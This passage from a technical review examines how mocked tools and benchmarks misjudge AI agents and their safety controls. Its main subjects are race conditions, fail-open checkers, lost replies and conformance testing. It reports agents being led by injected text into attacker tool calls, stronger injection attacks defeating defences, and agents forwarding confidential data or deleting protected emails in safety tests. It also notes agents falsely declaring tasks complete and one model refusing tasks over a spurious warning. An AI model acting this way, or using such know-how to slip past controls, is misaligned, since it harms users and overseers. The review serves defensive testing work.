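Testing the same agent on the same tasks in simulated and live environments avoids most of these problems. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024) did this with SeeAct, an agent that operates websites. The agent attempted 90 tasks on stored copies of web pages and again on the live sites, where a person watched each run and judged whether the task succeeded.

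SeeAct completed substantially more tasks on the live sites than on the stored pages. The strict offline score counted any departure from the one recorded route as a mistake, even if the agent would have reached the goal another way, so it understated what the agent could do. The offline test was also misleading about which model was better. GPT-4 was much worse than FLAN-T5-XL, an older model, at choosing individual steps offline, but it completed 4.4 percentage points more of the tasks live.

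The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to update some tasks, such as those with flight dates in the past, and scored the stored and live runs differently. *WebCanvas* (2024) compared offline and live runs of another web agent and warns about the same difference in scoring. Some of the gap may come from the scoring rule rather than the stored pages, although anyone testing on a recording more or less has to use that rule.

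This evidence all comes from ordinary tasks. In a safety test, an agent that cannot leave the recorded route also cannot leave it to do something harmful, so the test is probably biased towards a false pass, by an unknown amount. Cached tools also do not always lower scores. *MapSatisfyBench* found slightly higher scores with cached or simulated tools. The joint test by the Singapore and Korea institutes came closer to comparing safety on mocked and live tools, but their set-ups differed in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

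A large drop in scores on a live benchmark can have causes other than the switch from mocked to live tools. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The best agent tested completed 61% of them, although developers had reported close to 90% on an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager. WebVoyager also uses live websites, so mocking can't explain the gap. Its tasks were easier, however. A simple agent that ran a Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic grading also agreed poorly with human judgement.

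The same study does give a reason to distrust old recordings. Xue and colleagues based their work on Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of stored web pages. They checked 650 of its tasks and found that 47% were either impossible on the current sites or had outdated reference routes.

### When a mocked benchmark misjudges a defence

An audit by Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found faults in several mocked benchmarks, with effects in both directions.

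Agent Security Bench was designed to measure whether injected text could trick an agent into calling an attacker's tool. However, it added that tool to the agent's selection even when the agent had not chosen it, then counted any use of it as a successful attack. When auditors let GPT-4o choose its own tools from the full set, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. The original figure greatly overstated the agent's vulnerability, so any defence could appear to solve a much larger problem than the one that existed.

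The same benchmark could make a defence look worse than it was. The auditors' own defence, the Sanitizer, is a language model that removes suspicious instructions from tool replies before the agent sees them. With it in place, the benchmark still counted 16.3% of the original attacks as successful. According to Bhagwatkar and colleagues, this was because some "attack" tools did nothing harmful, so the Sanitizer had nothing to remove, but the benchmark counted calls to them anyway.

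The benchmark also measured useful work poorly. Its mocked tools returned fixed replies whatever the agent sent, and it only checked whether the agent had called the expected tools. One Llama model got a perfect score by calling every tool at every step. An agent could also get full marks if it transferred money before checking the balance.

Most of AgentDojo's faults concerned the user's original task. Sometimes the malicious text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill it had to pay. No defence could recover the missing amounts, so the benchmark understated how useful a defended agent could be. Some checks were also too strict, and failed an agent that sent the right message plus an extra one. After repairs, GPT-4o with no defence completed 72% of tasks under attack, up from 61%.

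A defence can also look good because the test covers only what it was built for. Sakib and colleagues tried three of AgentDojo's defences on three models in the banking tasks:

| Defence | Attacks succeeding through tool replies | Attacks succeeding through tool descriptions | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeat the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
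| Mark tool replies with delimiters | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Withhold tools that seem irrelevant | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the user's request seems to help in a test of tool replies but not in a test of tool descriptions. Withholding tools stopped every attack, but it also stopped the agent from doing most of its work. InjecAgent, another mocked benchmark, does not measure performance on ordinary tasks, so it would not have shown this drop in completed work.

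Weak attacks make defences look stronger more consistently than simulated tools do. The Sanitizer had reduced attack success to zero on AgentDojo. Bhagwatkar and colleagues then used stronger attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, first disguising their instructions as trusted information and then having a language model revise failed attacks over ten rounds. Attack success rose from 0% to 30% against the Sanitizer and from 8% to 75.5% against PromptArmor, a competing defence. The simulated Slack was the same throughout, so a more faithful copy would not have exposed either weakness.

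## Which failures of a safety control does a mock hide?

A test can miss failures because its attacks are weak or because the mock leaves something out. What the mock leaves out depends on which part of the system the tester has replaced.

### Three things a tester can mock

A tester can mock the service the agent acts on, a service the control relies on, or the control itself. Any of these mocks can produce a false pass, as the file-sharing example shows.

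Suppose the tester mocks the file store. The agent shares the pricing plan with "partners", an address at its own company, and the control allows the call because the address is internal. On the live store, that address is a mailing group. Dana, who works for a supplier, is a member and can open the plan. The mock doesn't support groups, so it adds the address to the access list as a single person. The test passes because it only checks that Dana's name is not on the list.

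Now suppose the file store is real and the tester mocks the company directory, which the control uses to tell colleagues from outsiders. The mock lists Dana as an outsider, so the control blocks the call. But the real directory still lists Dana's address under a guest account from an old joint project, so the live control treats Dana as a colleague and lets the plan through.

Testers also mock the control itself, especially when it involves a person. If sharing outside the company needs a manager's approval, a script that always refuses can stand in for the manager. The test then shows that the harness blocks sharing after a refusal. But a real manager may not refuse if they see only a file number and an "Approve" button forty times a day.

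A mocked test can miss any of the eight classes of failure below. Thousands of controlled runs support some of them, but others rest on little more than a plausible argument.

### Permissions that the mock does not enforce

Many controls rely partly on the service to enforce them. A company might give its agent an account that can read the finance folder but not share from it, and rely on the file store to block sharing. A mock that accepts every call from every caller, as the storage emulators discussed earlier did for some operations, can't test whether that restriction works.

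A missing permission check can look like ordinary success. Fagbola (2026), in *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform*, describes a banking system that serves several institutions and filters its data by institution. When developers combined five of its services into one program, they at first left out the component that identifies the caller's institution. The filter depended on that component, so requests went through unfiltered and still returned a success code. The developers then made the program refuse to start without the component, but a version that named the component without connecting it still passed this check.

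A mock with only one institution's data would hide a leak between institutions, because it would contain no other institution's data. Fagbola added a second institution and tried eleven calls that crossed between the two or tested users' permissions, and all eleven had the correct outcome.

The emulated cloud that hosted these tests also caused a permission error. Its load balancer, which distributes incoming requests, redirected one request and lost the login token, so every caller was refused. Amazon's load balancer forwards such requests without redirecting them.

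The evidence that mocks skip permission checks is good for storage services but thin for email, chat and calendars.

### Changes between the check and the action

A control can give the right answer and still fail if the facts change before the action happens. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. For example, the control confirms that a folder is internal, a colleague shares the folder with the supplier, and a second later the agent saves the pricing plan there. A service that accepts a deletion now and completes it later, as Azure does, creates a similar gap. Most mocks hide this kind of failure because nothing in them changes unless the agent changes it.

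Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, tested spending limits against concurrent requests. In the smallest example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits and two agents each ask to transfer 1 more. The control checks both requests before either transfer completes and allows both, which takes the team to 11. Peng then sent 256 competing transfers against a budget with room for 50. A simple control that read the budget and then made the transfer let through 79 on average, and one built on the policy language Cedar let through 81. Versions that protected the budget between the check and the end of the transfer let through exactly 50.

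Waiting for a person's approval lengthens the gap between the budget check and the transfer. Peng held some transfers for one second to simulate a review while others drew on the same budget. Rechecking the budget after approval prevented overspending, but by then competing transfers had used the money each approved transfer needed. Reserving the money at the time of the request kept spending within the limit and the approvals valid.

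Peng's tests used scripts instead of language models and made conflicts deliberately common, so the rates don't predict how often real agents will collide. But the tests do show that a local test can expose this failure if it lets several clients act at once.

Typical agent benchmarks do not include outside changes to data between an agent's calls. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined the correct sequence of calls for 66 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo, the simulated office benchmark described earlier. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read. AgentDojo's inboxes and calendars change only through the agent's own calls, so none of these 56 tasks can reveal a failure caused by outdated information unless a tester adds outside changes. In the simulated Slack workspace, the gap between two such calls averaged 1.7 seconds, and combining them into one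 operation cut it to 0.07 seconds.

Web pages change even faster. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that changed while the agent was deciding what to do. An advertisement might load over the button the agent meant to click, a price might refresh, or a login code might expire. They found that agents throughout the group could act on an outdated view of the page. Checking the page again just before each action reduced the gap between observing and acting from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. A stored copy of a page, like those in some of the web benchmarks discussed earlier, would normally hide this problem.

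The control's own rules can also change. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested a control that acted on a saved copy of its policy. In 240 evaluations, the control carried out 120 actions that the current policy forbade and none of the 120 that the current policy allowed. The evaluations focused on policy changes, so this 50% rate of forbidden actions is not an estimate for normal use. When the control reread the policy before acting, it carried out one forbidden action.

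Few studies so far have examined these gaps in agents. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only the work on AgentDojo tasks and the work on browser agents. But the mechanism is well established, since operating-system developers have dealt with it for decades.

### A timeout after the action has succeeded

A mock where every call either works or fails cleanly hides the failures that happen when a call works but its reply is lost. For example, a control might enforce a $500 refund limit by adding up confirmed refunds. An agent requests a $450 refund and the payment service issues it, but the reply is lost. The agent sees a timeout and sends the request again, so the customer receives $900. The control allows the second refund because the first was never confirmed and so wasn't counted.

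Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing and email, to study this. The sandbox can inject twelve kinds of fault, and it keeps a ledger of every action that a service actually carried out. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. The six strongest models duplicated actions at very different rates depending on the fault:

| What went wrong | What the agent finds if it checks at once | Episodes with a duplicate |
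|---|---|---|
| Service acted, but its reply was lost | Usually the completed action | 0.5% |
| Service acted, but returned an error | Usually the completed action | 8% |
| Request was still in progress at the timeout | Nothing yet | 56% |
| Network delivered the request twice | No error prompts a check | 74% |

Checking before retrying doesn't help much when the first request is still in progress. The agent looks for a refund, finds none and sends another, and then the first one goes through. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) points out that a "not found" reply can mean that the action never ran, is still running, or has finished but isn't visible yet. Repeating the request is harmless only if the action never ran.

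Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in progress. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label the agent attaches to a request so that the service carries it out at most once. Offering keys on every action that could create a duplicate cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also recommends keys, because a check before each retry still leaves a small window for duplicates.

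Mocks that update instantly understate how often agents duplicate an action after a lost reply. Among agents that checked before retrying, 0.8% created a duplicate when the service showed new actions immediately, compared with 13.4% when there was a delay. Agents declared the task complete in 90% of the episodes that contained a duplicate, so their own reports don't help detect the failure either.

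This is the best-measured of the eight classes. The measurements come from a mock and show what agents do after the fault occurs, not how often real services lose replies.

### The control's own dependencies fail

A control may need a database, a directory or another model to decide whether to allow an action. If one of these stops responding, the control can block the action (fail-closed) or let it through (fail-open). The file-sharing control, for example, might treat a failed label lookup as "no label" and forward the call. Testing won't expose this failure if the mock's label lookup always succeeds.

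Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, examined Oathpost, a product that checks agents' tool calls against a company's policy. Three of its behaviours would be easy to miss in a test where everything works:

- The default setting is fail-open. Even a role that is supposed to enforce the policy lets calls run when the decision service is unavailable, unless the operator changes the setting.
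- Oathpost keeps recent call counts in a separate store. If that store is down, it treats the counts as zero for any role that isn't both enforcing and fail-closed. It marks the affected rules "not evaluated", but a limit on repeated calls no longer stops anything.
- Each worker process handles at most 64 requests at a time and turns further ones away. To the agent's software, this looks the same as an outage. With the fail-open setting, heavy traffic alone can therefore let calls through unchecked.

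Shaw then injected 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes, network failures and full storage, in 70 runs with 155,946 requests. Every decision that reached the agent's side had a matching record. In another test of 17,810 calls under three of the faults, no call by a fail-closed role ran without a recorded approval.

Such failures can go undetected. In a deliberately weakened version, Shaw configured the database to confirm each record before saving it to disk. Crashes erased seven decisions over five runs, but the log passed its tamper check every time because removing the newest entries leaves the rest of the log intact.

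*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter for coding agents that should block when its classifier takes too long, sends an unreadable reply, or returns a decision the filter doesn't recognise, or when the connection fails. A mock classifier that always returns "allow" or "block" on time would test none of these errors.

Shaw's results are detailed but cover one product, which its developer tested on one laptop. They show that a sensible-looking set-up can fail open, but not how common this is among other controls.

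### Side effects that the call does not mention

Moving a file into a shared folder can share it with everyone who has access to the folder, without a call to the sharing tool. Adding a guest to a calendar event may also send that guest its attachments. A control that inspects only sharing calls will miss both.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a correct rule can still fail if the control has a wrong description of what a tool accesses, does or returns. As a remedy, it proposes an "effect contract", a list of the data a tool may use or send, the people who may receive that data and the changes the tool may make elsewhere. Someone has to update the list whenever the tool changes.

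A mock has the same weakness as these descriptions. A tester who forgets inherited access when writing the control's rules will probably forget it again when writing the mock. The test then passes because the mock omits the same access that the control fails to check.

Shaw (2026) measured a similar shared error in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*. Oathpost evaluates each request with two policy engines and refuses to decide if they disagree, but the engines share some code. Five of the faults that Shaw planted in the shared code made both engines wrong in the same way, and the tests caught them only because someone had written down the right answer beforehand.

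Nobody has measured how often controls miss indirect side effects, so the case for this class of failure is based mostly on reasoning. The closest evidence is that emulators and language models often get stored data wrong even when their replies look right.

### A second route to the same result

An agent blocked from sharing the pricing plan may still be able to email it or paste its contents into a support ticket. If the mock provides only the sharing tool, passing the test doesn't show whether the control blocks these other routes. Real office suites have many such routes, and each new integration can add another.

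*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) compared two protective products in 24 runs. SafeAgents let data out in both attacks that used a permitted channel. A restrictive version of OpenShell prevented the leaks but also made both legitimate uploads fail. Another part of the test checked whether the agent could be made to change protected files. The agent changed none of them, even in the baseline runs, so the zeros there are not evidence that either product prevented anything. A mock that lacks the route an attack needs will also record zero, whether or not the safety control works.

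A product may also use different code to check calls that take different routes. Oathpost can intercept a call in the agent's own program, at a gateway in front of an MCP server, at a network proxy, or in a hook that a coding agent runs before using a tool. Shaw sent the same cases through all four and made 1,865 comparisons. The decisions matched except in five cases containing unusually large numbers, where the hook never checked the call against the policy. Sessions set to fail-closed refused the call, but fail-open sessions did not stop it.

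The test set-up can also leave a route mostly untested. Of the 1,540 cases that Oathpost's decision service could evaluate, 1,188 could not go through the hook. For 857 of them, this was because of how the test software was configured, not a limit of the hook. A summary of only passes and failures would have hidden this gap. Shaw reported these cases separately, with a reason for each.

### Paging, rate limits and volume

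Services often return long lists one page at a time. Suppose a control checks a folder's access list before the agent saves a confidential file there, and the live service returns 100 names per page. If a supplier who shouldn't see the file is number 130 and the control reads only the first page, it will allow the save. A mock folder with five names fits on one page, so a test that uses it won't reveal this failure.

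Volume also affects how quickly a control can answer. Shaw found that Oathpost could make a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer while answering 99% of requests within half a second. The rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 across five runs on the same machine. A test with one agent making a few calls will not come near that limit, but a company with hundreds of agents might.

Rate limits affect the control's lookups as well as the agent's actions. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) injects rate limits, truncated responses and empty responses as faults. It distinguishes a brief limit from an account suspension, which retrying cannot fix. A control needs to handle both, because an agent may keep trying as long as the lookup fails.

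Agents seem to handle clear messages like these well. In Li's sandbox, explicit errors such as rate limits and outages led to duplicate actions in only 0.4% of episodes. But this result is about agents and is only weak evidence about controls. The example of the unread second page is based on how paging works, not on a measurement of how often controls make that mistake.

### Drift after the test

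If a file store changes its default sharing setting from "people in this company" to "anyone with the link", a mock built before the change keeps the old default and the test keeps passing. The test would also keep passing after the label field was renamed, as described earlier.

For agents that use MCP, drift can also come from the tool descriptions that servers supply. If a server changes the wording, the agent can behave differently even if the company running it has changed nothing.

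Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the public MCP registry, a directory of available servers. Of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the server's description or destination changed while its identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes were probably harmless rewording, but 4.2% of the servers had moved to a different host under the same name.

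Bharti (2026) found a lower monthly rate in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, which followed the registry for 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries and 3.3% of descriptions changed. About three-quarters of the servers never changed during the study. These figures are compatible with Kraishan's because Kraishan counted only servers with several versions and included changes over as much as a year.

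Neither study observed the tools themselves. The registry does not store tool definitions, so a tool can change completely while its entry stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) came closer by repeating the same calls for up to 77 days, and counted seven tools whose behaviour had drifted. It excluded another tool whose answers changed with outside conditions. Nobody had altered that tool, but its distance from its original answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 after 55 days. A recording of it would therefore have been useless within two months.

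Users may not notice such changes. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, current clients (the programs that connect agents to MCP servers) do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. *ETDI* (2025) notes that clients typically do not recheck a definition after a user has approved the tool. Both papers focus mainly on servers that turn malicious after approval, but a legitimate update can also invalidate an earlier test.

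There is strong evidence that MCP listings change, and some evidence that the tools behind them change too. It is unknown how many of these changes break a safety control.

### When a mock is the better test

Several of these failures are too rare to wait for on a live service. A tester can't make Azure save a record and then report an error, but can set up a mock that does.

Engineers at Azure Batch, Microsoft's service for running large computing jobs, built such a mock. Deligiannis, Ganapathy and colleagues (2020), in *Building Reliable Cloud Services Using P# (Experience Report)*, describe how they tested the component that manages groups of virtual machines. They used P#, a programming framework with its own testing tool, and wrote an imitation of Azure Storage in about 800 lines. When the component tried to save a record, the mock could:

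- time out or return an error without saving anything
- reject the change because the record had been modified in the meantime
- save the record and report success
- save the record and report an error

Azure Storage can do the last of these. The testing tool repeated each test thousands of times, trying different outcomes and orders of events. It stored its choices, so an engineer could replay a failure exactly. The engineers also mocked the timers, so that a timeout could occur at any moment, and simulated crashes of the component under test. Running 10,000 iterations with crashes took about two minutes on a laptop.

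The team found hundreds of bugs this way, including some that appeared only when several failures and timeouts coincided. The features it had tested with P# then ran in production for more than a year with no reported bugs. Other Azure teams adopted the method, and some problems did reach production, each caused by a missing test or an incomplete mock. The teams had based their first mocks on the public documentation and corrected them whenever they noticed a difference from the real service.

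This is an experience report from people who developed P#, and it has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the mocks. It does describe the mocks' limits clearly. Even a thorough search of a mock's possible outcomes will not reveal an outcome that nobody included in it.

Researchers have begun to inject faults into agents' tools in a similar way. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used a program placed between agents and real MCP servers to delay, drop or alter the replies. They based the mix of faults on discussions of problems in 1,774 open-source MCP projects. The mix was 71% explicit errors, 19% wrong or malformed content, and 10% delays or missing replies.

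With these faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its score as one with 20 billion. These figures come from a stress test, and the mix of faults doesn't show how often each one happens in normal use, because developers are more likely to report a persistent bug than a brief interruption.

Faults that look like normal replies may be the hardest for agents to handle. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) recorded real tool replies and replayed them with one of 12 kinds of fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the worst passed 77. In most failures, the agent confidently used a wrong reply rather than crashing. Once an agent departs from the recording, AgentCheck sends its later calls to the real tools, so it is safer to run the tests in a test tenant than in a production account.

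An injected fault tests an agent or a control only if it occurs during the trial. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) attached some faults to particular tools, chosen from the known solution to each task. Even so, a missing tool affected only 71% of the relevant trials and a changed input format only 74%, presumably because some agents never called that tool. Counting the unaffected trials as successes would make an agent, or a control, look more robust than it is.

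A mock is also enough for pure decision logic. Checking whether a $600 refund exceeds a $500 limit doesn't require any outside service, so testers can run thousands of such cases quickly. Shaw generated 1,360 cases for Oathpost, and five of them exposed the faulty hook that the hand-written cases had missed.

Such tests should examine the request as well as the decision. Shaw deliberately removed arguments from requests before they reached the policy service. In 97 of 217 cases the decision stayed the same, and only a comparison with the recorded request revealed the loss. A control with this fault would look correct until a rule depended on the missing argument.

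### What each kind of environment can reveal

The entries in the table below follow from how each kind of mock works. Nobody has measured them as detection rates. "If recorded" means the tester has captured the relevant reply from the real service, and "if built in" means the tester has added the behaviour to the mock. "Unreliable" means a language model might produce the behaviour, omit it or invent something different.

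Drift is the only class that always requires checking the live service again. But "if recorded" and "if built in" apply only when the tester already knows what to include. Unanticipated behaviour of any class will usually appear only on the live service.

| Failure class | Recording | Emulator | LLM-simulated tool | Live service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions not enforced | If recorded | If built in | Unreliable | Yes |
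| Delayed effects and changes between check and action | No | If built in | Unreliable | Yes, but hard to time |
| Timeout after success, then a repeat | No | If built in | Unreliable | Yes, but rare |
| Control's own dependency fails | If recorded | If built in | If built in | Yes, but rare |
| Indirect side effects | If recorded | If built in | Unreliable | Yes |
| Second route to the same result | No | If built in | If built in | Yes, if the agent has all its usual tools |
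| Paging and rate limits | If recorded | If built in | If built in | Yes, at realistic volume |
| Drift in schemas, defaults or tool descriptions | No | No | No | Yes, if the test is repeated |

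## How is a mock checked against the live service?

The obvious way to check a mock is differential testing, which sends the same calls to the mock and the live service and compares their replies. Mazhar and colleagues used it on storage emulators. Neither matching nor differing replies prove whether a mock is correct, because a live service may have several valid responses to the same call. For example, it might share a file at once, or reject the request because the account has reached a rate limit.

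### The conformance relation

The computer scientist Jan Tretmans developed a definition of conformance that allows for this. Input-output conformance, or ioco, compares an implementation (the program under test) with a specification (a model of what the program may do). *Talking quiescence* (2012) gives the idea in plain terms: the implementation must never produce an unexpected output when it receives only inputs that the specification allows. In symbols, implementation *i* conforms to specification *s* if

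out(*i* after σ) ⊆ out(*s* after σ)

for every sequence σ in the specification. Here σ is what has happened so far, such as "create a file, receive its ID". The expression out(*i* after σ) is the set of all outputs the implementation might produce next, and ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand one.

Input/output conformance testing treats silence as an output. Otherwise a program that never replied would conform to every specification, because its empty set of outputs is a subset of any other set. *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing* (2016) explains that theorists added a symbol for silence, δ, to rule out such programs. An implementation may stay silent only where the specification includes δ. For a web service, δ means that a request never gets a reply, which a tester can only recognise by waiting for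 a time-out.

To apply the definition to a mock, treat the mock as the implementation and the live service as the specification.

### Why a mock needs two inclusions

When an agent shares an existing file, the live file store may report success, refuse because of a rate limit, or fail to reply. A mock that always reports success conforms, because success is one of the three permitted outputs, but it never reproduces the two failures.

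Adding a second situation, in which somebody has deleted the file before the agent tries to share it, separates several kinds of mock:

| | Replies if the file exists | Replies if the file is gone | Mock within live? | Live within mock? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | success, rate limit, silence | not found, rate limit, silence | | |
| Fixed stub | success | success | No | No |
| Emulator without faults | success | not found | Yes | No |
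| Emulator with faults and an invented refusal | success, rate limit, silence, refused | not found, rate limit, silence, refused | No | Yes |
| Emulator with the right faults | success, rate limit, silence | not found, rate limit, silence | Yes | Yes |

The fixed stub fails when the test includes a missing file. The emulator without faults conforms in both situations, but it can't test how a control handles a rate limit or a lost reply.

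The two inclusions protect against different mistakes. If the mock's replies all lie within the live service's set, any failure found on the mock could also happen live, so it is not a false alarm. If the live service's replies all lie within the mock's set, a control that handles every reply the mock can return will also handle every live one. This inclusion matters most for safety testing because it rules out false passes, but ioco doesn't require it.

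This guarantee holds only if the tester tries every reply the mock can give. In a single run, the mock can hide a failed control by refusing a request that the live service would accept, as an LLM-simulated tool can. In practice, a mock therefore needs to be able to give every reply the live service can give, and no others.

### What recordings can and cannot settle

Nobody outside the company that runs a service has a full list of the replies it may return. A recording shows one of those replies, after one sequence of calls. If the mock can't produce that reply after the same calls, the recording is enough to prove that the mock doesn't cover everything the live service can return. It is harder to prove that the mock returns something the live service never would, because a reply that nobody has recorded may still be possible. For that, the tester needs the documentation, or a good reason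 to think that the service always answers this call the same way.

The specification in ioco can leave out some inputs, and after one of those the implementation may do anything and still conform. Recorded sessions rarely include forbidden calls, so if they are a tester's only specification, the mock could answer a forbidden call in any way and still pass every comparison.

*Time for Quiescence* (2025) notes that the implementation must accept every input at all times. Most mocks don't, because they leave out part of the service. *Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing* (2013) also describes a testing hypothesis, the assumption that a model of this kind can describe the program adequately. A live service that its developers keep changing may fit one model this month and another next month, so the result of any comparison may go out of date.

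### How ClawsBench checked five office services

ClawsBench, the office benchmark mentioned earlier, shows what a careful comparison involves. Li and colleagues built emulators of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack, each with its own database, and put all five through the same four steps:

1. **Capture.** A script makes calls from a real account and saves each request with its reply. The saved pair is called a fixture.
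2. **Compare.** The mock's reply must have the same field names and types of value as the fixture, at every level of nesting. An empty list must have the same form, and calls that change data must have the same side effects.
3. **Test.** Automated conformance tests repeat these comparisons of structure whenever the mock changes.
4. **Track coverage.** A file records which endpoints (the operations a service offers) have been built, recorded and tested.

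One command runs the whole process. The results for each service were:

| Service | Endpoints built | Fixtures | Conformance tests | Recorded quirks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 62 of 67 | 33 | 39 | 12 |
| Calendar | 38 of 38 | 31 | 24 | 13 |
| Docs | 3 of 3 | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Drive | 41 of 57 | 42 | 89 | 9 |
| Slack | 45 of 83 | 57 | 161 | 15 |
| Total | 189 of 248 | 169 | 328 | 65 |

The mocks cover 76% of the endpoints overall but only 54% of Slack's. Any of the missing operations could be another way to reach a result that a control is supposed to prevent. Gmail and Calendar also have fewer fixtures than endpoints, so at least 36 of the endpoints Li and colleagues built had no recorded reply to compare with. Even where an endpoint has one fixture, that fixture records only one of its possible replies.

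The quirks are surprising behaviours of the real services that the team noticed while studying the fixtures. Docs has the most, 16 for only three endpoints, which suggests that the number of endpoints is a poor guide to how hard a service is to imitate.

### Eleven kinds of mock bug

The comparison exposed 11 recurring kinds of bug, and the team fixed examples of each before testing any agents. In the most common kind, the mock returned the whole record after a change, while the real service returned only a few fields. In the second most common, the mock returned a field with an empty value where the real service left the field out.

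A control can depend on these seemingly trivial differences in format. One bug was that a mock put too much detail into lists. Suppose the file-sharing control reads the confidentiality label from search results, but the live service shows the label only when a program opens the individual file. The control would work on the mock and find no label on the live service. Another bug was that a mock left out things every real account contains from the start.

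Li and colleagues list the kinds of error by frequency, and the two least common concern behaviour. In one, the mock applied the wrong rule for how a call changes the stored data. In the other, it returned a fixed value where the real service calculates one. The ranking is weak evidence about which bugs remain, because a method that mostly compares field names and types is much better at finding format errors than behavioural ones, though behavioural errors may also be rarer.

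### What the comparison left open

Li and colleagues documented two differences that they chose not to fix. The mock always includes a field saying whether the user created a calendar event, while Google Calendar includes it only when the user did. They accept this difference because none of their scoring programs uses the field, but somebody else's control might. The mock also handles comments and permissions for documents at a Docs address, while Google handles them through Drive. A control that recognises sharing requests by their web address would therefore need a different rule on the mock.

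Permissions are a larger gap. The Drive mock stores permissions and lets files inherit them from folders, but tests of structure don't establish that it refuses every caller the real Drive would refuse. The mocks also showed agents a warning that authentication was disabled. GPT-5.4 refused 39 task runs because of this warning when it ran through the OpenClaw framework, but through OpenAI's Codex it continued despite the same warning. A mock that matches the fixtures can therefore still change an agent's behaviour by showing it a warning that the live service would never send.

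The mocks have no rate limits, realistic delays or simultaneous users, so they leave out most of the errors in the worked example above. Li and colleagues say they cannot confirm that simpler mocks would have produced different scores. Running the same agents on checked and unchecked versions of these services would show how much checking the mocks changes a safety result, but nobody has done this yet.

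### ClawsBench's safety results

Of the 44 tasks, 24 test safety, for example by tempting the agent to forward confidential figures or delete protected emails. Agents that had full instructions for the services took a harmful action in 7% to 33% of safety runs, depending on the model and the harness. Without instructions, agents on OpenClaw did so in at most 4% of safety runs, but mostly because they were unable to do much at all. They completed at most 8% of ordinary tasks.

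GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw had the lowest rate of any fully instructed agent, at 7%. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to its refusals, so the warning about authentication may have made the model look safer than it is.

The highest rates came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. With instructions for the services but no general safety rules, it acted harmfully in 48% of runs, compared with 18% for the same model on OpenClaw. With the safety rules added, the figures were 33% and 23%. The mocked runs did not explain the gap between the two programs. Li and colleagues read the source code of both and found that Gemini CLI's safety checker, itself a language model, allows every action if it is switched off, has not started properly or has no policy to apply. They attribute the gap to this fail-open design. The explanation is plausible, but OpenClaw also restricts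 which commands an agent can run, and the study did not repair the checker and repeat the test.

### Masking values that always differ

Two correct replies to the same call will rarely be identical, because each file gets a new ID and each record has its own timestamp. Comparing only data types avoids this problem but misses real errors. For example, "viewer" and "editor" are both text, so a mock that grants the wrong level of access would pass.

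Masking replaces the changeable values before the comparison, and it can hide just as much if the tester masks too broadly. Suppose the live service creates a temporary permission at 10:02 that expires at 10:32, while the mock creates one at 10:05 that expires at 10:05 the next day. If the tester masks all four times, the replies match, even though the live permission lasts 30 minutes and the mock's lasts 24 hours. Comparing the time between creation and expiry would reveal the difference.

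IDs can also differ between the mock and the live service. In each set of replies, a tester can replace the first file ID with "file-1" wherever it appears, the second with "file-2", and so on. The original IDs then don't have to match, but the comparison still shows when a reply refers to the wrong file. If an error message mentions an ID, the tester should replace only the ID, so that the comparison still distinguishes "not found" from "not allowed".

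Testers can decide what to mask by capturing the same call twice from the live service. Values that stay the same in both captures should normally match in the mock too. Values that change need their own rule, such as a format, an order or a duration. If the captures differ in substance, for instance because one hit a rate limit, the mock should be able to return either reply.

### Starting from the same state

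A comparison means little if the mock and the live service start with different data. ClawsBench can restore each mock's database to a saved copy, but a tester can't do that to Google's servers. A live account also keeps data from earlier tests. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by rebuilding the state of the office suite Lark from before each recorded call.

Building the state through the service's own calls is usually easier. The tester creates the same folder, files and permissions on both sides, then reads everything back before the test begins. Reading everything back also reveals default items, which Li and colleagues found missing from their mocks and which a tester who copies only the test data would overlook.

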